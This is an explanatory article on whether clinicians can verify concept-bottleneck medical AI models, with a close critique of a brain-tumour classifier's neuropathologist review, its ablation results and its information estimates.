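# Can clinicians verify interpretable-by-design medical AI, and what does an independent expert's validation establish?

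## What a concept-based clinical model shows, and what a clinician is asked to check

Concept-based models are machine-learning systems that predict findings with clinical names, such as necrosis in a tissue slide or a spiculated (spiky) margin around a breast lump, and present a diagnosis as following from those findings. They are part of a wider effort to make medical AI "interpretable by design". Most image-reading systems are deep neural networks, which turn pixels into a diagnosis through millions of learned numbers that a doctor can't interpret individually. A concept-based model adds the named findings as a step between the image and the diagnosis. Its developers often ask a specialist to review the findings and the diagnosis, and report the specialist's agreement as validation. Researchers disagree about how much that agreement shows.

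In this field, a concept is a clinical finding that developers train a model to predict as a step towards a diagnosis. Doctors usually have a vocabulary for these findings before the model is built. Radiologists, for example, describe breast lesions with the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), a standard lexicon from the American College of Radiology. According to *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the radiologist finds the lesion, describes features such as its shape, margin, orientation and echo pattern, and then assigns a risk category that helps decide between routine follow-up, more imaging and a biopsy.

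### A diagnosis in two steps

The standard definition comes from Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. A concept bottleneck model consists of two functions. The function g takes the input x, for instance an ultrasound image, and returns one score per concept, usually between 0 and 1. The function f takes those scores and nothing else, and returns the diagnosis. The whole model is

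ŷ = f(g(x)).

The name "bottleneck" refers to the short list of scores through which all information about the image must pass. Koh and colleagues built a bottleneck model that grades the severity of osteoarthritis from knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and joint-space narrowing. The constraint did not reduce accuracy on this task. The bottleneck versions had an average error of 0.418 to 0.435 on the severity grade, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network.

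Training requires images labeled with both the concepts and the diagnosis. Developers can train g and f separately, train g first and then f on g's output, or train both together on a weighted sum of concept and diagnosis errors. Joint training lets diagnosis errors change the concept scores. This is one possible source of leakage, in which the scores carry information about the diagnosis beyond what the concept names mean.

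A made-up breast ultrasound model with two concepts shows the arithmetic. "Hypoechoic" means that the lump looks darker than the tissue around it. Let f be

logit = −2 + 3 × spiculated + 1 × hypoechoic,

where the logit is a running total that converts to a probability by the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)). Suppose g returns 0.9 for "spiculated" and 0.5 for "hypoechoic". The logit is −2 + 2.7 + 0.5 = 1.2, which gives a 77% probability of cancer. The radiologist sees two familiar words, two scores and the result, and can also read from the weights that a spiculated margin counts three times as much as a dark interior.

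Now suppose the radiologist looks at the image and finds the margin smooth. Setting "spiculated" to 0 by hand brings the logit to −1.5 and the probability to 18%. Changing a concept's value to see what happens to the diagnosis is called an intervention. It can correct a mistake or answer a what-if question about the model. Koh and colleagues stress that an intervention changes a number inside the model, not the patient. In their hypothetical example, swelling accompanies arthritis but doesn't cause it. A model may still use swelling to predict the arthritis grade, and correcting its swelling score may improve the prediction, although inducing swelling in a real knee would not cause arthritis.

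Real models behave less neatly than the toy model, and correcting a concept score can make a diagnosis worse even in a strict bottleneck. In *Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound*, Bunnell, Glaser and colleagues (2024) built a bottleneck from five BI-RADS properties, using 8,854 images from 994 women. With a linear f like the one above, the model reached an AUROC of 0.863. (AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random cancer above a random benign lesion; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The researchers then corrected the wrong concept scores. Setting each one to 0.51 for the correct value, just over the threshold, raised the AUROC to 0.885, though the confidence intervals overlap. Setting the same scores to 0.99 lowered it to 0.839. The researchers suggest the likely reason is that f had learned from g's softer scores and had to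 extrapolate.

### Why designers widen the bottleneck

A strict bottleneck can use only the concepts on its list. If those concepts miss information that the diagnosis needs, accuracy suffers. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) call this problem concept incompleteness in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*. Complete lists are hard to draw up and expensive to label, so designers commonly loosen the bottleneck.

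One way is to hand f more than a single number per concept. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, have the network compute two lists of numbers from the image for every concept, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent", together with a score p. They then mix the lists in proportion to the score:

ĉ = p × c⁺ + (1 − p) × c⁻.

The mixed list ĉ is the concept embedding, and f takes the embeddings as input. The clinician still reads p. To intervene, someone sets p to 1, which makes ĉ equal to c⁺, or to 0, which makes it equal to c⁻. During training, the designers also randomly replace p with the true value so that f learns to respond to corrections.

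The extra room allows two patients with identical concept scores to get different diagnoses. In the toy model, let the embedding for "spiculated" hold two numbers, let f weight them by 3 and 2, and let c⁻ be zero throughout. Patient A has c⁺ = (1, 0) and patient B has c⁺ = (1, −1). Both have a score of 0.9 for "spiculated" and 0.5 for "hypoechoic". Patient A's logit is again 1.2, or 77%. Patient B's is −2 + 2.7 − 1.8 + 0.5 = −0.6, or 35%. The clinician sees the same findings for both patients, but the difference in diagnosis comes from the embedding's second number, which has no name.

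The other common loosening is a residual path, a connection that carries information to the diagnosis around the concept scores. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as a sum. In the notation used so far,

ŷ = f(g(x)) + r(h(x)),

where h(x) stands for the image features inside the network and r is a small extra predictor. They tried it on skin lesions with eight dermatological concepts. On one set of images the concepts alone gave an AUROC of 0.736, the version with the residual 0.801 and the original unrestricted network 0.821. On another set the same eight concepts nearly sufficed (0.947 against 0.963), so how much a list misses depends on the task. Because Yuksekgonul and colleagues fit r last and keep the concept part fixed, a user can delete r and see what the concepts alone would have predicted. They also warn that r may dominate when the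 concepts are insufficient.

Suppose the residual adds 1.5 to the toy logit. The first image now gets 94%, and setting "spiculated" to 0 lowers that to 50%, compared with 18% in the strict model. Bunnell and colleagues saw something similar when they added one unnamed unit to their breast ultrasound bottleneck. The AUROC before any correction rose to 0.875, the best of their concept models, but moving the wrong concept predictions just past the threshold no longer improved it. They interpret this as a sign that the model ignores the BI-RADS features in favour of the extra unit. That is slightly too strong, since pushing the same concepts to 0.99 still lowered the AUROC to 0.851. Marcou and colleagues try to reduce the trade-off by learning how concepts and residual vary together, so that correcting a concept also shifts the residual, but they tested this on photographs of birds and other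 animals.

Recent medical models use both devices at once. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptM3oE*, classify brain tumours from tissue slides with

ĉ = p × c⁺ + (1 − p) × c⁻ + γ × ψ(z),

where z is the network's internal description of the slide, ψ projects it into the embedding, and γ is 1 or 0, a switch for the residual. When they cut a two-level version back to plain concept scores, its macro-F1 (a measure of accuracy averaged over tumour types) fell from 0.747 to 0.368. A designer facing those two figures has an obvious reason to choose the embedding.

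Some systems score concepts without basing the diagnosis on those scores. *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (Harmanani, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that computes the diagnosis and the concept scores side by side from the same image features. A language model then writes an explanation from both, a narrated trace. In breast ultrasound tests, this model reached an AUROC of 94.2%, against 92.0% for a version that forced the diagnosis through the concepts. The two designs could look the same on a clinician's screen, but editing a concept score in the side-by-side design cannot change the diagnosis. Koh and colleagues distinguished such designs from concept bottleneck models for that reason.

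### Built-in concepts and heat maps

Developers build concepts of this kind into the model from the start, or at least train the model to produce them. The older approach is to train an ordinary network and compute an explanation afterwards. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, likewise distinguish models that are transparent by design from "post hoc" techniques for networks that are not. The most familiar post hoc technique in imaging is the heat map, which colours the regions that most influenced the output. Grad-CAM is a widely used method for making one.

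A heat map marks a location in an image but does not identify the finding there. *Interpretable polyp classification via end-to-end Concept Bottleneck Models with vision-language concept alignment* makes this case for colonoscopy, where Grad-CAM can highlight a region of the bowel wall but does not show which feature of shape or blood vessels mattered. In the breast example, a red patch on the edge of a lump could reflect spiculation, a blurred border, or a measuring mark left on the image.

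Clinicians seem to prefer explanations that name findings to heat-map-style ones. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews three prostate MRI studies. In one, ten radiologists rated heat-map-style explanations poorly for trust and understandability, mainly because the highlighted locations were wrong. In a second study of ten radiologists, explanations of this kind did not improve lesion detection. In the third, seven radiologists who used interactive concept explanations reported better understanding and trust, and their scoring was more accurate. The samples are tiny, the designs differ, and the studies measured how radiologists rated the explanations and performed with them, not whether the explanations were true of the model.

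### Plausibility and faithfulness

The usual terms for those two properties, plausibility and faithfulness, come from research on natural language processing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They add that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" has to be verified, and that faithfulness comes in degrees, since every explanation simplifies and so leaves something out.

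*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026), from a group at the US Food and Drug Administration, applies the distinction to medical imaging, using the terms plausibility and fidelity. It measures plausibility more narrowly, by how well an explanation overlaps with what human experts have marked as relevant. In the paper's example, a classifier separates sick from healthy patients by reading patient information in the background of the image, a shortcut that predicts the label in the data but has no medical bearing on it. A heat map highlighting that text would seem absurd to any radiologist, but it would be faithful because it correctly shows what the classifier uses.

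A second program could instead list "spiculated margin, hypoechoic" as the explanation for the same classifier's verdict on a lump that has both features. The radiologist would find each feature in the image, know that each raises suspicion, and agree, even though the classifier still relied on the text in the background. This explanation is plausible but unfaithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg think that combination may be the worst one when somebody acts on the explanation believing that it describes the model.

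Medical writers rank faithfulness and plausibility differently. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, treat faithfulness as necessary in biomedicine and plausibility as important but not essential. Lago and colleagues want an explanation to pass on both before clinicians spend time judging its usefulness, and they check plausibility first. Their faithfulness checks don't need a clinician. One scrambles the model's learned numbers, and if the explanation stays the same, it did not depend on them. Another removes the feature that the explanation ranks highest and measures how much the model's output changes.

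### Four questions for an expert

An expert review is a study in which specialists judge a model's reasoning traces, the accounts of which concepts led to the diagnosis in each case. "The expert agreed" can mean several things in such a study, because a specialist can face any of these questions:

- Is the concept present in this image? (Does this lump have a spiculated margin?)
- Does the concept bear on this diagnosis? (Do spiculated margins point towards cancer?)
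- Does the trace read as sound reasoning? (Do these findings, taken together, support a 77% suspicion?)
- Is the diagnosis right? (Does this patient have cancer?)

Specialists do not always agree on whether a concept is present in an image. Bunnell and colleagues had a second radiologist re-read part of their data and measured agreement between the two readers on 620 lesions using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.730 for the margin but only 0.309 for posterior features, the appearance of the area behind the lump. There is therefore no firm standard for judging a model's score for posterior features. It is easier to judge whether a concept is relevant to a diagnosis, because the answer is in textbooks and an expert can give it without seeing the image.

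A model can reason soundly in its explanations and still diagnose poorly. Harmanani and colleagues asked a radiologist, who did not know the pathology results, to score explanations of 20 cases on whether the text interpreted each concept correctly, whether it combined the concepts coherently, and whether the BI-RADS category followed from the features under the guideline. On breast ultrasound, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5VL-7B scored 100%, 100% and 98%, but it detected 30% of the cancers and classified none of the benign lesions as benign. Its explanations applied the guideline well, but often to findings that the images did not support.

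Clinicians who review heat maps answer similar questions. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, three blood pathologists rated whether Grad-CAM focused on diagnostically relevant parts of the cell, which is a judgement about where a pathologist would look, and their average rating was 4.3 out of 5.

A radiologist can answer all four questions from the image, the trace, the textbook and the biopsy result, without examining what the model computed. If a strict bottleneck and a side-by-side model both displayed 0.9, 0.5 and 77% for the same lump, the radiologist would have to give them the same marks, even though editing "spiculated" would change the bottleneck's diagnosis and not the side-by-side model's. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation measures plausibility and should not be used to test faithfulness. They point out that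 people who could already see how the model worked would not need the explanation.

Clinicians have still been asked in some studies to judge whether explanations are faithful to the model. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), four specialists with at least ten years' experience compared pairs of written explanations for 50 patient episodes and scored them for faithfulness, with the source analyses open in a separate window. Their agreement was no better than chance (kappa −0.06). They barely agreed on the quality of the clinical reasoning either (0.04), so part of the problem was that free text is hard to rate at all. *CBX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for grading the explanations of concept bottleneck models, combines faithfulness and persuasiveness in one rating scale. The top mark goes to a "highly faithful, coherent explanation a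 domain expert would find convincing", and there is no separate mark for an explanation that convinces the expert but misdescribes the model.

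## One case in full: a brain tumour model reviewed by one neuropathologist

ConceptM3oE, the brain tumour model mentioned earlier, is a good case to examine in detail because its developers published its architecture, the accuracy of several stripped-down variants, and a neuropathologist's comments on four cases. In the abstract of their May 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues call its reasoning traces "validated by an independent neuropathologist" and the approach "inherently verifiable". Two of them, Ding and Wang, repeated the phrase "inherently verifiable" in *Concept-Guided Multimodal Mixture of Experts for Interpretable Computational Pathology* (2026), which they submitted to a National Cancer Institute event in July.

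### From a slide to a reasoning trace

The main data are 199 tissue slides from 196 patients aged 29 or younger, collected at Dell Children's Medical Center in Austin, Texas. The slides fall into four classes: ependymomas, which are tumours of the cells that line the brain's fluid-filled spaces; low-grade tumours of the central nervous system; high-grade tumours of the central nervous system; and "non-glial" tumours, which don't arise from glia, the brain's supporting cells. Wang and colleagues trained and tested the model in ten rounds, holding back about 20 slides each time and never splitting a patient's slides between training and testing. They also tested it on a public collection of gliomas, but all four reviewed cases come from the hospital.

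The model has two inputs, both from the same slide. One is the image, cut into small patches that a pretrained pathology network has converted into numbers. The other is a cell graph, a map of how the cells lie relative to one another. In *PathMoE*, this model's predecessor, software builds the graph by detecting the cell nuclei and linking each to its five nearest neighbours (Yu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026).

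Both inputs go to four sub-networks, technically called "experts" but here called "branches" to avoid confusion with human experts. To make the branches specialise, the developers add random noise to one input at a time during training and measure how much each branch's prediction changes. The training objective rewards the slide branch when its prediction changes with noise in the image but not with noise in the graph, and the graph branch for the reverse. It rewards the redundancy branch when its prediction stays steady whichever input is noisy, which favours evidence present in both. It rewards the synergy branch when its prediction changes with noise in either input, which favours evidence that needs both. A small gating network then weights each branch for each slide, and the weighted sum of their outputs is the diagnosis.

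Every branch predicts ten concepts. Five describe morphology, which a pathologist can see on an ordinary stained slide: cellularity (how dense the cells are), pleomorphism (how much they vary in size and shape), mitotic activity (how many are dividing), necrosis (dead tissue) and Rosenthal fibres (protein deposits typical of some slow-growing tumours). The other five are biomarkers that laboratories detect with separate stains: GFAP, synaptophysin, INI1, H3K27M and ALK1. GFAP marks glial cells and synaptophysin marks neuronal ones. Loss of INI1 and the H3K27M mutation each point to particular aggressive tumours. The model has to infer all five biomarkers from a slide that doesn't show them directly, so a neuropathologist also needs the stain results to check those scores.

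In the two-level version, each branch computes the morphology concepts, then uses them and its own internal description of the slide to compute the biomarkers. Each concept has a score and an embedding of 16 numbers. With ten concepts, the embeddings contain 160 numbers per branch, or 640 across the four branches. The published traces rank the concepts by their contribution to the diagnosis and show the top five or six, each with one score.

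Wang and colleagues don't explain how the four branches' scores for a concept become the one score in the trace, and the branches differ greatly in how well they recognise concepts. For cellularity, mitotic activity and ALK1, the redundancy and synergy branches reach AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.86, while the slide and graph branches are near or below chance. Yet the graph branch receives, on average, more than half the total weight for both high-grade tumours (0.562) and low-grade ones (0.527). The developers acknowledge the mismatch, calling the graph branch the model's diagnostic "heavy lifter" and explaining that learning to diagnose and learning to recognise concepts are distinct objectives. So the branch with the most weight in a high-grade diagnosis may be no better than chance at recognising cellularity, one of the findings pathologists use to grade such a tumour.

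### Concept labels from GPT-4

The biomarker labels came from the hospital's database, which records whether each stain was positive, negative or not performed. *Clinically-Informed Modeling for Pediatric Brain Tumor Classification from Whole-Slide Histopathology Images* (Nguyen, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which used slides from the same hospital, describes similar records. These labels are reliable, at least where a laboratory ran the stain.

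The morphology labels are less direct. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4, a language model, read all 199 pathology reports and grade each of the five findings on a short scale. For necrosis, the options were absent, focal, definite and pseudopalisading (dead tissue ringed by tumour cells). If a report didn't mention a finding, they left that label out of training. The concept scores are therefore trained to match GPT-4's interpretation of a pathologist's written description of the tissue.

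The developers checked 20 of the reports by hand. GPT-4's agreement with a board-certified pathologist exceeded 85% for cellularity, necrosis and vascular proliferation, and was 70–75% for pleomorphism and mitotic activity. Vascular proliferation isn't one of the ten concepts. Rosenthal fibres are, but the developers give no figure for them. If all 20 reports mentioned mitotic activity, GPT-4 and the pathologist disagreed on five or six of them. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the subjectivity of the finding in children's tumours. That is plausible, but the subjectivity also limits how well any model trained on these labels can score mitoses.

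### Four slides and their "expected" column

For the review, Wang and colleagues chose one correctly classified slide from each class. They listed the concepts that contributed most, along with the "expected" status of each, the model's score, and a short rationale from the neuropathologist.

| Slide | Matches | Disagreements | Neuropathologist's comment on the concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-grade | 5 of 6 | Mitotic activity: expected high, score 0.019 | All six inform the assignment to this class |
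| Low-grade | 6 of 6 | None | All six fit; Rosenthal fibres are non-specific but helpful |
| Ependymoma | 4 of 6 | Synaptophysin: expected high, score 0.023. Rosenthal fibres: expected low, score 0.576 | Reasonable, but they don't justify this class on their own |
| Non-glial | 5 of 5 | None | All pertinent; the two most important leave two classes open |

The model was clearly wrong to score mitotic activity close to zero, because the pathology report for that slide records six mitoses per ten high-power fields (the small areas in which pathologists count dividing cells). Wang and colleagues report the miss and say that the remaining evidence was enough to recover the correct class. Counting H3K27M among the five matches on the same slide is generous, since its "expected" entry is a dash, although the neuropathologist's rationale does use the negative result to rule out one specific diagnosis.

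The ependymoma comment matters more. According to the neuropathologist, experts diagnose this class largely by tumour morphology, growth pattern, GFAP, retained INI1 and cell density. Growth pattern isn't one of the ten concepts, and cell density is one but wasn't in the top six. The model still reached the right diagnosis, so it either used something outside the list or weighed the listed findings differently from a pathologist. The non-glial comment raises a milder version of the same problem. The neuropathologist writes that when GFAP and synaptophysin are both negative, the tumour could be non-glial or high-grade, and that the other three findings are helpful but non-specific.

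Wang and colleagues leave out several details that would help a reader weigh the review. They don't say how they picked the four slides from the many that the model classified correctly, who the neuropathologist was, or in what sense the reviewer was independent. They also don't say whether the reviewer knew the model's diagnosis, or wrote the rationale before seeing its concepts. The wording of the rationales suggests that the reviewer saw the concepts first. In all four, the reviewer comments on the model's list, with phrases such as "All six concepts are reasonable", which a pathologist could not have written from the slide alone.

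It is also unclear who filled in the "expected" column. The caption for the high-grade case describes it as the status the neuropathologist expected, but the appendix with the other three cases calls it "textbook-expected" and attributes only the rationale to the neuropathologist. If the column holds the textbook profile of each class, a system could match every entry on a correctly classified slide by recognising the class by any means and then outputting that class's textbook profile.

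Many of the entries are also easy to guess. One could give the same answer for every slide: GFAP and INI1 present, everything else low or absent. Counted in the same way, this fixed answer matches 16 of 23 entries, against the model's 20. It matches 2 of 6 for the high-grade slide, 5 of 6 for the low-grade one, 5 of 6 for the ependymoma and 4 of 5 for the non-glial tumour. The fixed answer benefits from hindsight, and the model clearly beats it on the high-grade slide, but the fixed answer does better on the ependymoma.

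For biomarkers, the hospital's own stain results would be a better standard than an expectation. In the non-glial case, the neuropathologist uses synaptophysin to tell neuronal tumours from glial ones, so "high" is an odd expectation for an ependymoma, which is glial. The model's score of 0.023 may have been right. If the laboratory stained that tumour for synaptophysin, the score can be checked against the result in the database.

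A reviewer can learn more about a model from its errors than from its successes. Nguyen and colleagues, from the same research group, asked an expert to comment on slides that their models got right and slides they got wrong, including three that every model misclassified. When a low-grade tumour with unusually dense cells was classed as high-grade, the expert suggested that two of the models might be giving too much weight to cell density. This is a guess about how the models work, based on looking at a slide, but a developer could test it. In the review of *PathMoE*, by contrast, Yu and colleagues had a neuropathologist comment on four slides, all of which the new model had classified correctly and the baseline had misclassified.

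### How well the scores alone can diagnose

The traces show concept scores, so it matters how well those scores alone can support a diagnosis. Wang and colleagues trained variants whose final layer receives only the scores, as in a strict concept bottleneck model, and others that keep the embeddings but switch off the residual path. The table gives macro-F1 for each. The two middle columns describe the same designs, for which the developers report two different sets of figures without explanation.

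| Concepts | Scores only | Embeddings and residual path | Same design, second report | Embeddings, no residual path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomarkers | 0.415 | 0.749 | 0.722 | 0.749 |
| Morphology, then biomarkers | 0.368 | 0.747 | 0.769 | 0.736 |
| Morphology | not reported | 0.773 | 0.752 | 0.773 |

Limiting the final layer to the scores cuts macro-F1 nearly in half. The simplest explanation is that most of the information used for the diagnosis is in the unnamed parts of the embeddings, which don't appear in the trace.

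Removing the residual path makes little difference to accuracy, which rises slightly in some rows and falls slightly in others. All the changes are small compared with the standard deviation between test rounds, which is 0.11 to 0.15. So the model does not need this bypass around its concepts to perform. But Wang and colleagues describe the variants without the residual path as having a "strict information bottleneck", which is too strong, because these variants still pass 16 numbers per concept. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) counts concept embeddings as a side channel in their own right, since nothing ties the extra numbers to a meaning that people know.

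The low figures for the score-only variants may also reflect their training more than the concepts, and better training might raise 0.368 considerably. Wang and colleagues note that strict bottlenecks are hard to train and sensitive to unequal class sizes, so they gave the variants without a residual path a rebalanced loss and a rebalanced sample of slides. The score-only variants apparently got neither, because the developers trained every model in that comparison under identical settings. The developers estimate that the morphology scores in such a variant carried no information about the class for the first 64 passes through the data. Koh and colleagues' knee X-ray model lost no accuracy to its strict bottleneck, so scores can be enough for some tasks.

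Training a small classifier to predict the four classes from the true concept labels alone, without images, would help separate the two explanations. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a similar baseline to judge whether a list of concepts is complete. If the classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.75, the problem would be that the score-only variants were badly trained, but if it reached only 0.45, the concept list would be too short for the task, as the neuropathologist's remark about ependymoma suggests. Wang and colleagues don't report this baseline.

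The traces list both morphology and biomarkers, so they must come from a variant trained on both, presumably the two-level one, which scored 0.747. The headline figure of 0.773 belongs to the morphology-only variant. Both scores are respectable. *PathMoE* scored 0.799 on the same slides, but it also used the text of the pathology reports. Yu and colleagues report 0.691 when the inputs are only the slide and the cell graph.

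### Proposition 1 and the optional concepts

Wang and colleagues regard the extra capacity as a strength, and they prove a result to support it. Let z be a branch's internal description of the slide before it computes any concepts. Let R₀ be z alone, let R₁ be z plus the morphology embeddings and their residuals, and let R₂ be all of that plus the biomarker embeddings. The mutual information I(R; Y) is the amount by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about the true class Y. Proposition 1 is the statement that

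I(R₀; Y) ≤ I(R₁; Y) ≤ I(R₂; Y),

and that the lowest achievable prediction error can only fall or stay the same as one moves from R₀ to R₂. The proof is short. R₁ contains everything in R₀, and adding columns to a table can't delete the columns already there. When the new columns are themselves computed from z, they add no information either, and the three quantities are equal.

The next step of the proof concerns the final layer, which makes the diagnosis. Any final layer that works on z alone also works on R₂, because it can set its weights on all the added columns to zero, so adding concepts can't reduce the best accuracy the model could reach on its training data. But a final layer with zero weight on every concept column diagnoses without the concepts. The guarantee holds only because the design permits this, so it doesn't extend to a strict bottleneck.

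However, the proposition doesn't show that this particular final layer can ignore the concept scores, because R₁ and R₂ both include z, whereas the final layer, as Wang and colleagues define it, receives only the embeddings. The embedding formula does show this, because the score p only sets the proportions of the "present" and "absent" lists in the mix. If training makes the two lists identical, the mix is the same for any value of p, so changing the score from 0 to 1 wouldn't affect the diagnosis. A pathologist could still see an excellent estimate of necrosis, because the network computes p from the two lists.

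No one has shown that the trained model behaves like this, and an extreme case is unlikely, but the training objective doesn't exclude it because it rewards accurate scores and accurate diagnoses in separate terms. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used random corrections to the scores to train their embedding models to respond to them. Wang and colleagues describe no equivalent.

The concepts do seem to affect what the network learns. With only 50 training slides, the two-level model reached a macro-F1 of 66.7%, against 56.4% for *PathMoE*, even though *PathMoE* also had the report text. With 150 slides the scores were 84.6% and 72.7%, and with the full training set of 164 they were nearly equal. These figures come from five random subsets at each size and vary widely, but they fit the developers' argument that learning to predict necrosis and cellularity helps the network learn useful features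 when data are scarce. But a network can benefit from that training without using the necrosis score to make a diagnosis.

### More information than four classes can hold

To show that the embeddings preserve the information needed for diagnosis, Wang and colleagues also estimated the mutual information between embeddings and classes. They report 12.3 to 14.2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) for the embeddings and 11.6 for *PathMoE*'s unrestricted features. The score-only variant reached at most 3.3 nats for morphology and 0.7 for biomarkers.

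Nearly all of these numbers are impossible. Information about the class cannot exceed the class's entropy, which for four classes is at most 2 bits, or ln 4 = 1.39 nats, when all four are equally likely. The embedding estimates are roughly nine to ten times that limit, and the 3.3 nats for the morphology scores is more than twice the limit.

The estimator is the likely cause. It fits one bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud to all the slides and a smaller one to each class, then calculates the information from the difference in their spread. This gives wrong answers when the classes form separate clusters. For example, if two equally common classes lie on a line, centred at −10 and +10, each with a variance of 1, knowing the position tells you the class almost perfectly, which is worth ln 2 = 0.69 nats. The overall variance is 101, so the estimator returns ½ × ln(101) = 2.31 nats. Wang and colleagues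 apply it in up to 20 dimensions to about 200 slides, and a rare class has very few slides for estimating its spread. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, reviews many studies of this type and warns that the estimates depend heavily on the method, need large samples, and can break rules that true mutual information obeys.

Part of the argument still holds if the estimates are treated as a rough index of how far apart the classes lie. They then suggest that the embeddings separate the classes about as well as *PathMoE*'s features do, which agrees with the accuracy figures. The comparison with the scores is weaker. Wang and colleagues say that score-only bottlenecks lose 70–95% of the information, but that figure means little because it is a percentage of an impossible quantity. The estimator also sums over up to 20 dimensions for the embeddings but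 at most ten for the biomarker scores, which favours the embeddings. The drop in macro-F1 is better evidence that the scores carry less information.

### What a "contribution" measures

Even a perfect set of accuracy figures for the variants would leave a question about the four reviewed slides. Each variant is a separately trained model, and its accuracy shows what that model can do without the embeddings or the residual path. It doesn't show what the reviewed model used. For that, Wang and colleagues rely on a measure called gradient times input. For a concept embedding c made up of the numbers c₁ to c₁₆, and an output y such as the logit for "high-grade", the contribution is

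|Σ (∂y/∂cᵢ) × cᵢ|.

Each term multiplies the output's sensitivity to one number by the size of that number. In the toy breast model described earlier, patients A and B both had a score of 0.9 for "spiculated", but their mixed embeddings were (0.9, 0) and (0.9, −0.9), with weights of 3 and 2 on the two numbers. The contribution of "spiculated" is therefore 2.7 for A and |2.7 − 1.8| = 0.9 for B. The measure attributes the whole embedding to the concept, including the number that has no name. In ConceptM3oE, the embedding also contains information from the residual path. When a trace ranks necrosis among the top six, then, the 16 numbers labelled "necrosis" had a large effect on the diagnosis, but the necrosis score itself may have had much less.

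The formula takes absolute values, so the measure doesn't distinguish support from opposition. H3K27M ranked in the top six for the high-grade slide with a score of 0.000, but its contribution alone doesn't show whether this negative result pushed the diagnosis towards high-grade or away from it. The traces also rank morphology and biomarkers in one list, although Wang and colleagues caution that the sizes of their contributions aren't comparable because they are measured against different outputs.

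The developers acknowledge the main limitation, which is that gradient times input is a local approximation and doesn't measure what would happen if a concept were removed. They leave intervention experiments to future work. Their appendix defines a suitable score, the change in the logit when a concept's embedding is replaced with a neutral one, but they report no results for it.

Other researchers have run similar tests. Debot and Marra replace the side channel with a value that doesn't depend on the image and count how often the prediction stays the same. On face photographs and handwritten digits, models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel, sometimes even when the concepts were sufficient for the task. The model in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* lets a user drop the side channel when making a prediction and see the result from the concepts alone.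 Running either test on the four reviewed slides would give some evidence of how much the model the neuropathologist reviewed relies on its side channel.

### What the neuropathologist's agreement supports

The review gives reasonable support to the claim that the model's concepts are relevant. On four slides, the neuropathologist judged all 23 listed concepts reasonable to consider for the diagnosis. The model could have failed this check, for example by ranking Rosenthal fibres first for a high-grade tumour. The review gives weaker support to the claim that the scores are correct, because the "expected" column may describe the class rather than the patient, and four hand-picked slides can't establish an error rate. The neuropathologist partly disagreed with the model's developers about whether the concepts are sufficient for the diagnosis, most clearly for ependymoma.

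Wang and colleagues go further and conclude that the model's predictions are "clinically faithful, not merely accurate". The high-grade and low-grade cases support this fairly well if "clinically faithful" means that the traces resemble a pathologist's reasoning. The review provides no evidence for or against faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because the neuropathologist judged the findings and not the computation behind them.

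The disagreements may be the most useful result of the review. Because the trace was written in a pathologist's vocabulary, a reader could compare "mitotic activity: low" with a report of six mitoses per ten fields and see at once that the model was wrong. A good first intervention experiment would be to set mitotic activity to high for this slide, in line with the report, and check whether the high-grade logit changes.

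## The view that models built on clinical concepts can be checked by clinicians

Supporters of concept-based models expect clinicians to catch and correct errors like the missed mitoses. They claim that a specialist can judge each finding from the image and that the model computes its diagnosis from those findings. If both claims are true, a specialist who checks the findings also checks how the model reached its diagnosis.

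### Models that are their own explanation

Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019) makes the best-known argument for building models this way. Rudin objects to the common practice of training a "black box", a model too complicated or too secret for anyone to follow, and then building a second model to explain it. Rudin argues that the explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it matched the black box perfectly, people could use it instead. If it matches 90% of the time, it misdescribes the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

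An explanation can also match most of a model's predictions without describing how the model makes them. Rudin's example is software that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Suppose the software uses age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. A second model could reproduce most of the software's predictions with a rule about race, and a judge who read that rule would wrongly conclude that the software uses race.

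Rudin's alternative is a model simple or constrained enough to serve as its own explanation. One such model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in the US justice system that needs more than 130 inputs. Anyone can apply the three rules by hand and see what they leave out, such as the seriousness of the current crime.

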